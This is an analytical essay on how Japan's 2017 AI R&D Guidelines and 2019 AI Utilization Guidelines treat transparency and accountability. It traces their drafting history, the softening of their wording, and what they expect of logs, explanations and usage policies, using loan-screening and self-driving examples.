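# Transparency and accountability in Japan's AI guidelines of 2017 and 2019

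## Where the guidelines came from and whom they addressed

An expert panel of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which oversees telecommunications, published two sets of voluntary guidelines on artificial intelligence. The panel was the Conference toward AI Network Society (ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議; "the Conference"). The *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* (*国際的な議論のためのＡＩ開発ガイドライン案*, 2017; "the R&D Guidelines") are for developers. The *AI Utilization Guidelines* (*ＡＩ利活用ガイドライン*, 2019) are mainly for companies and public bodies that supply AI services or use AI in their work.

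Both sets contain principles of transparency and accountability. Although neither has legal force, their exact wording matters because they were early government texts on the subject and because Japan took its drafts abroad, first to the G7 and then to the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation that adopted its own AI principles in 2019. MIC and the economy ministry later updated both sets and merged them with a third guideline into the AI Guidelines for Business, published in April 2024, according to the two ministries' *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024).

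### Verifiability, explainability and accountability

The transparency principle combines two ideas that are easily confused. The Conference toward AI Network Society's *Overview of 2019 Report* (2019) says, in its official but tentative English, that companies should "pay attention to the verifiability of inputs/outputs" of AI systems and to "the explainability of their judgments". Verifiability means being able to check afterwards what went into a system and what came out, while explainability means being able to give people reasons for the output.

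A system's inputs and outputs can be checked even when its decisions cannot be explained. Suppose a bank screens loan applications with a large neural network and logs every case. When a rejected applicant complains, an auditor can look up the income, debts and job history that went in and the score that came out, then run the same figures again to confirm the result. But the score depends on millions of numerical weights, and both the auditor and the bank may be unable to tell the applicant which fact led to the rejection. Conversely, a bank that uses a simple points table but keeps no records can explain how it decides, but cannot show what it did in this applicant's case.

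Accountability concerns people and organisations. In a footnote to the Utilization Guidelines, the Conference defined it as being able to explain the meaning of a judgment and the reasons for it, and to compensate where necessary, after making clear who is responsible. The aim is to gain the understanding of the person affected. (The English overview's phrase, "after clarifying with the person responsible", wrongly suggests consulting that person. The Japanese means establishing who that person is.) For the bank, this means that somebody has to answer for the refusal, give the applicant reasons, and pay compensation if the bank was in the wrong. Giving reasons is hard when nobody can explain the model, so the accountability principle relies partly on the transparency principle, although the two are listed separately.

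### From Takamatsu to August 2019

The wording goes back to an earlier MIC panel. From February to June 2016, 37 experts from the sciences, law, economics and other fields, chaired by Osamu Sudo of the University of Tokyo, studied what the ministry called AI networking, in which AI systems link to the internet and to one another. The risks they listed included algorithms becoming so opaque that people could no longer control the systems properly, and government use of AI making it unclear how governments reached decisions and who was responsible for them. The panel's interim report of 15 April 2016 contained eight principles for AI developers. *検討の背景及び今後の検討事項* ("Background and matters for future study"), a paper that the Conference's secretariat wrote later that year, recounts this history.

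Two weeks after the interim report, on 29 and 30 April, the G7's ministers for information and communications met in Takamatsu. Sanae Takaichi, then the minister in charge of MIC, had the eight principles handed out on a single sheet, the ministry's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. The first principle was transparency, described as "ensuring the abilities to explain and verify the behaviors" of an AI network system. The last was accountability, which researchers and developers owed to users and other stakeholders. MIC's model was the OECD's existing guidelines on privacy and security, which are also non-binding.

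*Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya, 2018), a set of slides by an MIC official, recounts that the other ministers agreed to Takaichi's proposal. Takaichi had asked the G7 to lead international discussions aimed at a non-regulatory, non-binding framework. The ministers did not commit to the eight principles themselves.

Still, Japan was early. The secretariat's paper surveys comparable American and European work, and most of the official texts it covers came after the Takamatsu meeting in April 2016: a draft report in the European Parliament in May, then reports from the White House and a British parliamentary committee in October. The founding tenets of the Partnership on AI, set up by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, date from September. The ideas were already in circulation, since the survey also lists older academic projects on robots and the law, and a British standards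 guide on robot ethics from that April. MIC, which conducted the survey, also had an interest in appearing early. But in the spring of 2016 there were few other lists of principles for AI developers that a government had proposed for others to adopt.

MIC then reorganised the panel into the Conference. According to the ministry's draft terms of reference, *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 開催要綱（案）*, the new body was to expand the eight principles into guidelines with commentary, as a draft for international discussion. It first met on 31 October 2016, with Sudo again as chair and Takaichi present. The Conference's minutes (2016) record that executives of Microsoft's and IBM's Japanese companies stood in for absent members. Firms that build AI therefore took part in the drafting from the first meeting, alongside academics, while other ministries and national research institutes observed. The secretariat's list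 of open questions included how the transparency and accountability principles related to each other and how much transparency to ask for.

On 28 July 2017 the Conference published the R&D Guidelines, now with nine principles, as the ministry's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017) announced. The title included the word "Draft" because the Conference meant the text as a basis for talks in the G7 and the OECD. That September, G7 ministers in Turin mentioned the guidelines in an annex to their declaration, though only as an example of the exchange of views since Takamatsu. In October MIC and the OECD held a two-day conference on AI in Paris. Tsuchiya's slides cover both events.

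A year later, on 17 July 2018, the Conference published ten principles for the user side in *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018), with discussion points under each one and a promise to settle the details later. From September 2018, Japanese members of the OECD's expert group on AI presented the Conference's drafts to the group as it prepared what became the OECD Recommendation of May 2019.

Meanwhile, on 29 March 2019, a Cabinet-level council on innovation strategy adopted the seven Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, one of which combines fairness, accountability and transparency. The council also wanted AI developers and businesses to write and follow their own principles, so companies needed more practical guidance. The Conference offered the Utilization Guidelines of 9 August 2019 as a handbook for this purpose. They contain the ten principles of 2018, somewhat revised, with commentary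 on how to carry out each one.

### Why users needed a text of their own

A second text was needed because of how the Conference defined AI. The R&D Guidelines define AI software as software that can change its own outputs or program during use by learning from data, information or knowledge, and give machine-learning software as an example. A developer can test such a system before release, but the system may have changed by the time it makes decisions a year later. If the bank in the loan example retrains its model every month on new repayment records, the developer may never see the model that turned the applicant down. Only the bank has the inputs and can keep the log. In 2017 the Conference therefore called for international talks on separate guidelines for the use of AI.

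This argument does not cover the many models that stay fixed after release, even though a bank that runs one still decides which data to feed it, how much weight to give its scores and whether to keep records. The Conference had a second reason, which fits these cases better. It argued in the Utilization Guidelines that writing down what to expect of users also helps to settle how developers, users and data providers should divide the work. It admitted that development and use cannot always be clearly separated, and recommended reading the two sets of guidelines together.

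### Who counts as what

In 2017 the Conference used two roles, developer and user, and warned that the same firm could be either one depending on the situation. A company that supplied a service running on its own AI was a developer, and a company that resold somebody else's was a user. By 2019 "user" covered anyone who used an AI system or service, including firms that sold AI services to others. The Conference then divided users by what they did with the AI. The table illustrates these roles with the example of a bank that has built its own loan-screening system.

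| Role in the 2019 text | Who it covers | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Those who research and develop AI systems | The bank, when it builds the model |
| AI service provider | Users who supply AI services, or updates and further training, to others as a business | The bank, when it sells screening to smaller lenders |
| Business user | End users who use AI in their work, including professionals and public bodies | The bank, when it screens its own applicants; the smaller lenders too |
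| Consumer user | All other end users | A customer who tries the bank's AI budgeting app |
| Data provider | Those who supply data to train other people's AI | The bank, when it passes repayment records to a fraud-detection firm |
| Third party | Those whose rights or interests are affected by AI that others use | The applicant whom the bank turns down |

One bank fills four of the six roles here. The Conference expected such overlap, and noted in the Utilization Guidelines that a company which develops an AI service, supplies it and also uses it in its own business is both a developer and a business user, and should consult both texts. In a worked example from the 2018 draft, the maker of a loan-screening system sells it outright but keeps updating and retraining it, and so becomes an AI service provider as well as a developer.

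In 2018 the Conference had a category of "indirect users" for people served by somebody who uses AI, such as a doctor's patients or a bank's loan applicants. The 2019 classification has no such category, and by its definitions these people are third parties, like a pedestrian hit by a self-driving taxi. Patients and loan applicants are the people most likely to want an explanation, and they do not operate or choose the system used to assess them.

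Each party's responsibilities depend on its role. The 2019 transparency principle applies to AI service providers and business users, not consumer users. Because "business user" covers everyone from a national bank to a village clinic, the Conference allowed for differences in capacity. A business user that uses a system without operating it may be unable to take as much care as others, but it should promptly ask the developer or provider to act when action is needed. A consumer who personally operates an AI system, however, may have to take as much care as a provider would.

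### Soft law, and the freedom to choose

Both texts are soft law, meaning published norms that carry no legal duty or penalty. The Conference chose this form deliberately, arguing in the R&D Guidelines that international guidelines should not aim at regulation because AI technology was still developing. The British parliamentary committee had also concluded, in October 2016, that it was too early for rules covering the whole sector. In a footnote to the 2019 Utilization Guidelines, the Conference described the text as a collection of matters it hoped users would address voluntarily, rather than one to be applied to the letter like a statute.

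Besides carrying no penalty, the guidelines let users choose which principles to apply. The Conference reasoned that AI serves many purposes, so not every use calls for attention to all ten principles. Users should select the ones that matter in their own case, given their field, the purpose of the AI and the social setting, and then decide which measures to take and how far to take them. This makes sense for a shop that forecasts umbrella sales, where nobody needs an explanation of the forecast. A bank that refuses loans has the same freedom. The commentary gives it strong reasons to select transparency, but the bank makes that choice, and the main text names no outside body to review that choice.

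The Conference therefore relied on the market to motivate companies. It hoped that if providers and business users took voluntary steps, consumers and third parties would trust AI more, and that this trust would increase demand for AI services. It cited no evidence for this, but noted that more companies were publishing their own AI principles and that some had begun to submit their uses of AI to in-house ethics committees.

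## What the 2017 guidelines asked of developers

The eight principles that Japan took to the G7 in April 2016 were about one sentence each. On 13 December 2016, six weeks after the Conference first met, its secretariat produced an issues paper on what those principles might require in practice. The secretariat put nearly every proposal to the panel as a question, so the paper is a starting point for discussion, not an agreed text. It is still useful to compare with the wording that the Conference published in July 2017, because it records what the drafters were considering before they consulted the public.

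### The proposal of December 2016

In the issues paper, the transparency principle was still to ensure that people could verify and explain a system's behaviour. The secretariat's reasons were to win users' trust and to make it possible to establish responsibility after an accident. It divided "behaviour" into inputs and outputs, communications, and judgments. It did not want separate requirements for machine learning, symbolic reasoning and other types of AI, because the types were changing quickly and developers were combining them.

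The detailed proposals covered AI that could endanger life, physical safety or other important rights, and AI used for major decisions about individuals. Developers of these systems were asked, without qualification, to make inputs, outputs and communications verifiable. They were asked only to try to make the system's judgment verifiable, as far as was technically and economically feasible. The secretariat set this limit because deep learning can turn the process of judgment into a black box, and it put the same limit on explaining the system's behaviour.

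For the loan-screening system, this would have required the developer to make it possible to check which data went in and which score came out. The developer would also have had to try to make the model's reasoning checkable and its refusals explainable, except where no method existed or the cost was too high. The 2016 version therefore already qualified the duty that matters most to a rejected applicant, which is explaining the refusal.

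Some panel members had asked for more. Takahashi said that source code, logs of actions, communications and judgments, and the grounds for decisions should be transparent in any kind of AI, but conceded that some designs could not be made explainable. The secretariat left source code off its own list and wanted to balance transparency against privacy, trade secrets and the secrecy of communications. It also suggested that developers could build AI to verify and explain the behaviour of the rest of the system.

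The December paper proposed that developers be accountable to users, third parties and society at large, both by explaining themselves and by listening to other people's views. Where a service provider stood between the developer and the end user, the developer could explain the system to the end user indirectly, through the provider. A separate proposal, under the safety principle, was that developers of AI that decides whose life to protect in an accident should explain its design and the reasons for it. Hori, the technical adviser to the drafting subcommittee, gave the example of a self-driving car, whose users would probably need to be told how it avoids collisions, and agree to this, before using it.

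### The wording of July 2017

The Conference reduced each principle to one sentence. In the English wording of Tsuchiya's slides, developers should "pay attention to the verifiability of inputs/outputs" and to the explainability of the system's judgments, and should "make efforts to fulfill their accountability" to stakeholders, including users. The table compares the Japanese wording of the two versions.

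| | Issues paper, December 2016 | R&D Guidelines, July 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Verb for transparency | 確保する (ensure) | 留意する (pay attention to) |
| What people should be able to verify | 動作 (behaviour: inputs and outputs, communications, judgments) | 入出力 (inputs and outputs) |
| What people should be able to explain | 動作 (behaviour) | 判断結果 (the results of judgments) |
| Verb for accountability | 果たす (fulfil) | 果たすよう努める (make efforts to fulfil) |

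The first change makes it harder for an outsider to check whether a developer has followed the guidelines. An auditor can ask for records to find out whether a developer has ensured that a system's inputs are verifiable, but finding out whether the developer has paid attention to the matter is much harder. A developer who considered keeping logs and decided against it could fairly claim to have paid attention.

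The second change removes communications and judgments from what should be verifiable. For the loan model, the applicant's data and the score should still be verifiable, but not the steps between them. The change also excludes the messages that the system exchanges with other systems, an odd omission for a panel whose subject was the networking of AI.

The third change narrows the sentence from explanations of behaviour in general to explanations of the results of judgments. Tsuchiya's English has only "judgments", so the narrowing isn't visible in translation. A developer could take the Japanese to mean that it is enough to give the reasons for a particular refusal, without explaining how the model works inside. That may be what most applicants want, but a regulator or researcher looking for a fault across thousands of refusals would need more.

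The change of verb turns accountability from something developers must deliver into something they must try to deliver. Japanese statutes often use 努める ("endeavour") for such duties, which usually carry no penalty. The secretariat had planned a non-binding text from the start, so neither "ensure" nor "fulfil" would have been legally binding, but developers' customers and critics lost a firm published expectation that they could quote.

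The 2017 guidelines weakened the 2016 paper's requests most on records of inputs and outputs. The 2016 paper had asked outright that these be verifiable, at least in high-stakes systems, while the 2017 guidelines asked developers only to "pay attention". The change was fairly small for judgments and explanations, where the 2016 paper had already asked only for effort within limits. The opacity of deep learning is a good reason for caution about judgments, but it does not justify weaker wording for inputs and outputs, which a developer can log however opaque the model is. Cost and privacy are better reasons, and a panel member, Yuasa, had raised both, asking who would pay to store the logs and where they would be kept.

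### When the wording softened

Part of the softening came before the public consultation. The secretariat revised its paper for release between 13 and 28 December 2016. MIC's *「AI開発ガイドライン」（仮称）の策定に向けて整理した論点に関する意見募集について（報告）* (2017) contains the later version. Developers had been asked to try as far as was technically and economically "feasible" (実現可能な). The revision changed this to as far as was "reasonable" (合理的な) in view of technical and economic circumstances. The difference matters when a developer can afford an existing method of explanation but thinks it costs more than it is worth. The method is feasible, but the developer can argue that requiring it would be unreasonable.

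The same version includes a remark by panel member Maruyama, who warned that a high standard of transparency could hold back AI development and proposed asking for "reasonable transparency" instead of complete transparency. The new wording closely matches this remark, although the secretariat did not state its source.

The ministry's paper also records differing comments from other members. Jitsuzumi said that the guidelines should not constrain developers, and that users of AI that met the principles should bear a fair share of the risk. For that reason, Jitsuzumi also wanted developers to tell users about both the benefits and the risks, and the secretariat added this to its proposals on accountability. Endo suggested that the demands for transparency and accountability might differ according to whether the AI made the final decision or only advised the person making it. The revised paper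 also explained what "judgment" covered, including the inference mechanism and the history of the system's training data.

The verb "ensure" was still there when the first consultation opened on 28 December. The consultation ran until 31 January 2017 and drew opinions from industry, academia and the public. The Conference's report of July 2017 lists the directions that the drafting took in light of these opinions and other material:

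- The guidelines would not set a standard with which developers must comply. They would be non-binding guidance on matters to keep in mind, and developers would be expected to account to users for how they had responded.
- They would be technologically neutral, so as not to hinder work based on a particular technology, such as deep learning, or a particular method, such as agile development. What the principles expected of a developer could vary with the technology.
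- They would take care over how developers and users should divide responsibility.

The first of these fits the new verbs well, since "pay attention" suits guidance better than "ensure". But the Conference does not name any company when it describes the changes, or attribute any change to a particular submission. It had also heard similar views at a symposium that MIC held in Tokyo on 13 and 14 March 2017, where the speakers included people from Microsoft, Google, the European Parliament and the OECD. The Conference concluded that participants broadly agreed on a non-regulatory, non-binding approach and on the importance of developers' accountability. This record does not show that industry lobbying caused the softer wording.

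The second consultation, from 14 June to 7 July 2017, changed little. The Conference says it then made slight amendments, such as fuller explanations. Its June draft already had the sentences on transparency and accountability that appear in the July text, word for word. The change from "ensure" to "pay attention" therefore happened between the end of December 2016 and mid-June 2017.

### What the commentary added, and where it stopped

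According to the Conference's own summary of the 2017 commentary, developers should respond to each principle within a "possible or reasonable" range (可能な又は合理的な範囲), given the characteristics of the technology and how the system is used. This third version of the limit in eight months drops the word "economic", but the guidelines still take cost into account, since one of their five basic philosophies is to lighten the burden on developers. The secretariat had reserved its detailed proposals for high-stakes systems. The principle itself now makes no distinction between a loan decision and a film recommendation, and this clause is where the system's use is considered.

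The commentary also contained concrete requests. Developers should test their systems in advance to assess the risks, checking that each system is formally consistent and sound in substance, and take suitable measures throughout development. They should also tell users that the system's outputs or program may change as it learns, so that users can respond. On this reading, a developer that sells loan-screening software to small lenders would warn them that the software may score the same applicant differently next year. Developers should also account to users and others for what they have done about the principles. This is close to a "comply or explain" rule, except that developers are asked only to make an effort to explain.

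The R&D Guidelines apply only once a system is connected to a network. They exempt development in closed spaces, such as a laboratory or a sufficiently secure sandbox (an isolated test environment). The Conference justified the exemption by citing academic freedom and the size of the effect on society. The secretariat had already proposed the same limit on 13 December 2016, arguing that a system cut off from outside networks posed relatively little risk outside the laboratory.

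Drawing the line at the point where a system goes online is sensible for safety but suits transparency less well, because developers often decide in the laboratory whether to use a simple model or an opaque one, and what to record about the training data. Those choices may be hard to reverse once the system is online. The secretariat recognised this problem and suggested reminding developers to prepare during closed development, so that their AI would conform to the principles by the time it was connected or put to practical use.

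### Incentives that the summary no longer mentions

In December 2016 the secretariat considered it too early for legal regulation, at least until harm became much more likely. But it did not expect publishing the principles to be enough. It reasoned that buyers also care about price and functions, so some would choose AI that did not follow the principles. It therefore proposed a companion text recommending that governments consider several incentives.

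One option was for governments to attach conditions based on the principles to the AI they bought and the research they funded. The secretariat quoted an October 2016 White House report that had suggested something similar for federal grants. Agencies would review their grant terms so that AI bought with the money produced its results in a sufficiently transparent way when it made important decisions about individuals.

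Another proposal combined certification with relief from liability. A developer could voluntarily give information about its AI to an independent expert body, which would assess the system against the principles. If a certified system later harmed a third party, the law would reduce or remove the liability of a user who had relied on the certificate. The provider or developer would take on a corresponding share, possibly through insurance, so that the victim could still claim compensation. This would have given a user such as a small lender a reason to buy certified software, and so given developers a reason to seek certification.

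The secretariat also suggested moving the burden of proof onto providers and developers when users or third parties sued them, whether or not the AI met the principles, because the people harmed would know far less about the system. This might have encouraged record-keeping more than any wording of the transparency principle, since a developer without logs would have struggled to defend itself. Oya, a panel member, warned that leaving matters to people's choices in the market could harm minorities and human rights. The secretariat responded by proposing that governments consider legislation in fields where such rights were at stake.

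The ideas on procurement, certification and liability all went out to consultation. The first version had suggested, as an example, that if certified AI failed, its users could be treated as not at fault for the failure itself. In the ministry's version of 28 December, the secretariat dropped that example and asked what the conditions for relief should be.

The Conference's 2017 summary of the guidelines and of the roles it gave to others mentions none of these incentives. The Conference asked governments and international organisations to encourage dialogue, and governments to support AI research and the developer community. It asked developers and users to share good practice, and standards bodies to publish recommended models in line with the guidelines. Whatever the Conference left for later study, the guidelines in this form relied on developers' own accounts of what they had done, with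 no certificates or independent assessments for buyers to consult.

### Disagreement over what counted as AI

Members of the Conference also disagreed about how broad the guidelines should be. The Conference defined AI as software that changes through learning. It meant this definition mainly for the specialised systems already in use, but left room for more general AI in future. Most members supported including autonomous and general AI. A minority thought general AI was too distant to need including, and feared that including it would restrict the freedom of research.

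Preferred Networks, a Tokyo machine-learning company, objected that the definition was far too broad because it fitted existing information systems in general. It made this argument in *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018), an opinion dated 7 May and addressed to the panel on the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. The company's example was the software that turns typed Japanese syllables into characters, which reorders its suggestions according to the user's earlier choices. Online shops and social networks adapt to their users similarly. The company said that anyone using such a definition should drop the word "AI" and write principles for information systems as a whole.

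This opinion came nine months after the guidelines, too late to influence their wording, and did not discuss transparency, but it points to a difficulty for the transparency principle. Few people would want the maker of a typing aid to ensure that every suggestion can be explained. Because the definition was so wide, the drafters had to either limit the firm demands to high-stakes systems, as the secretariat had proposed in 2016, or choose a verb mild enough for a typing aid. They chose a mild verb for the sentence of July 2017, so the developer of a loan-screening system faces no stronger requirement.

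## What the 2019 guidelines asked of providers and users

The Conference's Utilization Guidelines of August 2019 kept the mild verbs of 2017 but gave far more practical advice. Under the transparency principle, AI service providers and business users should pay attention to whether people can verify a system's inputs and outputs and explain the results of its judgments. Under the accountability principle, all users should make efforts to be accountable to stakeholders. The main text comments on both principles, and an annex of slides adds methods, examples and a chart of trade-offs.

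In its 2018 draft, the Conference had asked only AI service providers and business users to be accountable. The 2019 guidelines extended this to consumers, but that changed little. The commentary describes accountability as "expected" (期待される) of companies and public bodies but only "desirable" (望ましい) for consumers, as far as their knowledge and abilities allow. On this wording, someone whose smart speaker picks up a visitor's conversation should give the visitor some account of it, though a less thorough one than the speaker's maker should give.

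### Keeping logs

In its commentary, the Conference expected providers and business users to record and keep logs of inputs and outputs. This is firmer than the principle itself, since a bank that only considers keeping logs would not satisfy the commentary.

According to the commentary, logs help to find the cause of an accident and let a provider check whether end users are misusing a system, by mistake or on purpose. For example, the maker of the loan-screening software could discover from the logs that a small lender was using the software to screen job applicants.

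The annex to the 2019 guidelines lists eight matters to consider when keeping logs: their purpose, recording frequency, precision, retention period, protection from leaks and tampering, storage capacity, timestamps, and extent of disclosure. It sets no minimum for any of them. A bank could consider all eight and still delete its logs after twelve months, leaving an applicant who complains after eighteen with nothing to check. It could also keep perfect logs and disclose them to nobody.

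Where AI could harm people's lives, bodies or property, the Conference added that companies may need to log more often, more precisely and for longer, because finding causes and preventing a recurrence matter more. This fits cars and medical devices better than banks. A wrongful refusal damages the applicant's interests, but it is hardly the kind of accident the commentary describes, so the stricter practice probably does not apply.

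### Explaining a judgment

The commentary on explainability applies under a different condition, which the bank clearly meets. The Conference expected providers and business users to ensure explainability in view of the social context, for instance where AI may seriously affect individuals' rights or interests. The 2018 draft had named medical care, personnel evaluation, recruitment and financing as fields where this could happen.

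The passage's stated purpose is to convince and reassure users, and to offer evidence of how the AI behaves. But under the 2019 definitions, a loan applicant is a third party, not a user. Read literally, the passage is about reassuring the bank or the bank's customers who use its AI services. The applicant has to rely on the definition of accountability, which covers anyone affected by a judgment.

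Companies should first work out what kind of explanation the situation requires, then choose among several methods. The table shows how these methods apply to the loan model.

| Method | How it works | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | The company chooses a model that people can read | A points table that deducts ten points for each missed payment |
| Global explanation | Analysts replace the opaque model with a readable one that approximates it | A short decision tree that imitates the neural network's scores |
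| Local explanation | Software picks out the features or training examples that mattered most for one result, and may put them into words | A statement that existing debt was the main reason for this refusal |
| Data provenance | The company keeps track of when, where and why the training data was collected | A note that the repayment records came only from city branches |
| Input–output analysis | Analysts change the inputs little by little and watch the output | The bank raises the income figure in steps until the refusal becomes an approval |

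These methods provide different information. Provenance may show that the bank trained its model on an unusual group of customers, but not why it rejected the applicant. A decision tree that approximates the network can be accurate for most applicants but wrong for this one. A local explanation may identify debt as the main factor when the network relied on a combination of debt and address.

In the annex, the Conference did not ask companies to test whether an explanation matches what the model does. It mentioned verification only in a footnote, as one reason explainability costs money. This is a serious gap when the purpose is reassurance, because a plausible but wrong explanation can reassure people just as well as a correct one. The Conference did advise companies to find out from consumers where explanations fall short and to work on solutions with developers. It hoped that repeating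 this process and sharing the results widely would eventually solve the problem.

One of the annex's two worked examples concerns a system that judges from video whether a person may commit a crime. The only transparency measure on the slide is to keep track of how the data was collected, though a person flagged by such a system would surely want to know why. The slide is just an illustration, and it does mention human intervention under another principle, but it shows how little a company might take from the guidelines.

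### When to think about explanations

A table in the main text shows the phases in which providers and business users should consider each point. It lists logs under system implementation, deployment and operation. Accountability appears in every phase from building the AI onwards, but explainability only in the building phase, when the company collects data, trains the model and tests it.

This makes some sense, because a company that has already built an opaque model cannot easily make it readable. But the bank can only produce a local explanation of a refusal after the refusal has happened. And if it retrains its model every month, an explanation prepared before launch may describe a model it no longer uses. The Conference had justified separate guidelines for users on the grounds that AI can change during use.

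A small lender that buys a finished screening service should ask about explanations before it signs the contract. The Conference did tell readers to adapt the table where development and operation overlap, and one could treat each retraining as a return to the building phase, but that does not help a lender that never builds anything.

### Stricter expectations for public bodies

The 2018 draft had no separate passage on government under transparency. In 2019 the Conference added one, which expects public bodies to ensure explainability in light of the rule of law, administrative transparency and due process. Unlike the general passage on explainability, it applies to all four phases in the timing table. The annex suggests that public bodies:

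- include members of various social minorities in designing and developing the algorithm;
- explain which data they included or excluded, which policy choices they made in the design, how they assessed the social impact, and how they audit the AI;
- sign contracts that limit what developers and providers may withhold about the factors behind a judgment.

A town that allocates nursery places by software shows why these three pieces of advice matter. Fujitsu has developed an admissions algorithm for local governments, according to the Conference's *Report 2022* (2022). The algorithm uses mathematical optimisation instead of machine learning, so it may fall outside the guidelines' definition of AI, but it raises the same questions. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give to keeping siblings together, and that is a policy choice even if it appears only as a number in the software. Parents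 can argue about that choice if the town explains it, but the town can explain it only if the supplier has not kept it secret. The advice on contracts is the most useful of the three because it lets the town deal with secrecy before it buys, when it has the most bargaining power.

The binding Administrative Procedure Act also applies, and it generally requires agencies to give reasons when they refuse an application. In a May 2026 paper on planned guidelines for AI in administrative procedure, MIC proposed that the reasons for an AI-assisted refusal should let the applicant see which facts and rules led to it. An official would have to check the reasons, whether or not AI wrote them. This proposal is more precise than the 2019 text's general expectation of explainability.

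MIC had not yet settled whether citizens could request an agency's AI logs under the information disclosure law. It noted that agencies might have to withhold information that could harm a developer's competitive position. The OECD's *AI Utilisation Guidelines on Administrative Procedures Including Those Involving Citizens* (2026), a database entry from August, lists the planned guidelines as non-binding and still under development. It also notes that citizens cannot switch to another provider of government services. The Conference hoped that careful companies would be rewarded with customers who trusted them, but that incentive therefore has little effect on public bodies.

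### Information and dialogue

Under the accountability principle, the Conference expected providers and business users to give consumers and affected third parties information about the AI system's characteristics, and to talk with a range of stakeholders. They should do so in the spirit of the other nine principles, so a bank, for example, would have to discuss fairness and privacy as well as how its model works.

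How much providers and users should explain depends on the knowledge and abilities that "each" has (それぞれが有する知識や能力の多寡に応じ). The Japanese leaves unclear whether "each" means the people receiving the explanation or those giving it. If it means the recipients, a bank should explain its model more simply to a loan applicant than to an auditor. If it means those giving the explanation, a small lender that barely understands its software has less of a duty to explain it than the software's maker. The commentary for consumers uses the same phrase about the person giving the account, and one of the guidelines' basic philosophies is to divide roles according to expected ability and knowledge. Both suggest that "each" means those giving the explanation, although the other reading is more useful to applicants.

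This part of the commentary is also narrower than the Conference's definition of accountability, which includes reasons for a judgment and compensation where necessary. It mentions only information about the system, explanation and dialogue. Compensation appears in the annex under safety and security. In 2022, the Conference said that both of its guidelines had mainly used accountability to mean a responsibility to explain, whereas some foreign texts also use it to cover responding to incidents and providing relief.

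### The usage policy

The most concrete request under accountability is for a published policy on the use of AI. The Conference suggested that the policy state:

- that the company uses AI, with the name and nature of the technology if it can specify them;
- the scope and manner of use;
- the risks;
- a contact point for questions.

The annex offers sample wording for a service that relies on deep learning, warning users that the provider cannot guarantee the service will always work as expected.

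If the AI's judgments directly affect consumers or third parties, the company should publish the policy and inform people who ask. If the judgments may seriously affect people's rights or interests, the company should inform them without waiting to be asked. The bank would therefore tell applicants about its loan model when they apply. It should inform them again when the AI's behaviour changes, especially if the risks change too, and when it stops using the AI.

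The European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines treat telling people about AI, which they call "communication", as part of transparency. The Japan Deep Learning Association's *Study Group ‘AI governance and its Evaluation’ Report on the Session #2* (2020) notes that the Japanese transparency principle covers only traceability and explainability. But the Japanese usage policy covers much of what the EU text calls communication, so the two texts are closer than their transparency principles suggest.

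As an exception, the Conference did not necessarily expect a policy where AI is only an analytical tool to help people think, or where AI drafts a decision but a human makes it. Publishing a policy is still desirable in both cases. The second case applies only if the human's final say is guaranteed in substance (実質的に担保されている), so it would not cover a loan officer who approves two hundred scores an hour.

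The company itself judges whether it meets this test, and elsewhere in the commentary the Conference recognised how hard that can be. It warned that people may stop disagreeing with an AI even when they formally make the final decision. It proposed deciding in advance which points the human must judge, using explanations from an AI that can give them. A bank with an opaque model will therefore struggle to show that its loan officers really decide. If it claims the exception anyway, applicants may never learn that it used AI and so have no reason to question its claim.

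### What companies may keep back

According to a note in the Conference's English overview, the transparency principle does not call for companies to disclose their algorithms, source code or training data, and readers should consider privacy and trade secrets when interpreting it. Both points were already in the 2018 draft.

The note still allows requests for information such as logs, explanations, records of where data came from and the usage policy. It also does not stop a company from disclosing its source code, or a public body from demanding it in a contract. But without the model, an outsider cannot rerun the applicant's figures to check whether the score is right. Verification then depends on the bank or an auditor it chooses.

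The reference to trade secrets could let a company withhold more. The bank might say that the weight it gives to debt is a secret, and so refuse to tell the applicant what counted most. The Conference asked for trade secrets to be considered, not for them to override disclosure, but it named nobody other than the company to weigh the two.

The Conference also advised users to consider trade-offs. According to its chart, keeping more logs raises costs and increases security and privacy concerns. Making a system more explainable has the same drawbacks and may also reduce accuracy. The security concern is reasonable, since detailed explanations show outsiders how a model responds to different inputs. The annex warns elsewhere that others may copy a model or reconstruct its training data.

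The chart shows general tendencies without measurements. Simple models often predict about as well as complex ones on ordinary financial data, so the bank should compare the two before it accepts an opaque model. The Conference did not ask for such a comparison or set a minimum level of explainability. In its 2018 draft, it had asked in what cases and to what extent companies should keep logs and ensure explainability. Its 2019 answer was mostly a list of things to consider in light of the social context.

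### A self-driving car hits a pedestrian

The annex's other worked example is autonomous driving. It says only that, after an accident, those responsible for the AI should be able to explain what happened and make efforts to be accountable. The rest of the commentary contains enough detail to work out how the guidelines would apply in such a case.

Suppose a privately owned car is driving itself at 50 km/h when it prompts the driver to take over. Two seconds later it hits a pedestrian. The manufacturer is both a developer and an AI service provider, because it developed the AI and still updates it. The driver is a consumer user and the pedestrian is a third party.

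The Conference described how such a car might work. An AI system judges from camera images whether to drive or stop, while a separate system receives the human's emergency-stop command. A third system combines the two and controls the brakes and steering. Investigators could not tell from a log of the AI's judgments alone whether the AI missed the pedestrian or the brakes failed to respond. They would also need the images, the takeover request, the driver's actions and the commands to the brakes, with everything timed by the same clock. The car covers about 14 metres every second, so one record per second would be far too few. The commentary's reason for more frequent and more precise logs is that lives are at stake. But the cameras also film passers-by, so keeping more video increases the risk to their privacy, as well as storage costs.

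To explain why the car did not stop, engineers could use a local method to see which parts of the image influenced the AI. They could also brighten the image step by step to find out how bright it had to be for the system to brake. The pedestrian would need a plainer explanation, perhaps that the car could not recognise people in dark clothing at dusk. The manufacturer has to prepare for this before the car goes on the road, because nobody can add missing records after a crash.

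The wording on responsibility is unusually firm. Where a human is due to take over under certain conditions, it "needs" to be clear in advance who is responsible before, during and after the handover. The provider should explain the conditions to the driver beforehand and arrange any necessary training. But the Conference did not say who should be responsible at each stage. A manufacturer could make responsibility perfectly clear by writing terms that hold the driver responsible from the moment of the takeover request, with two seconds to react, but pedestrians would not have agreed to those terms.

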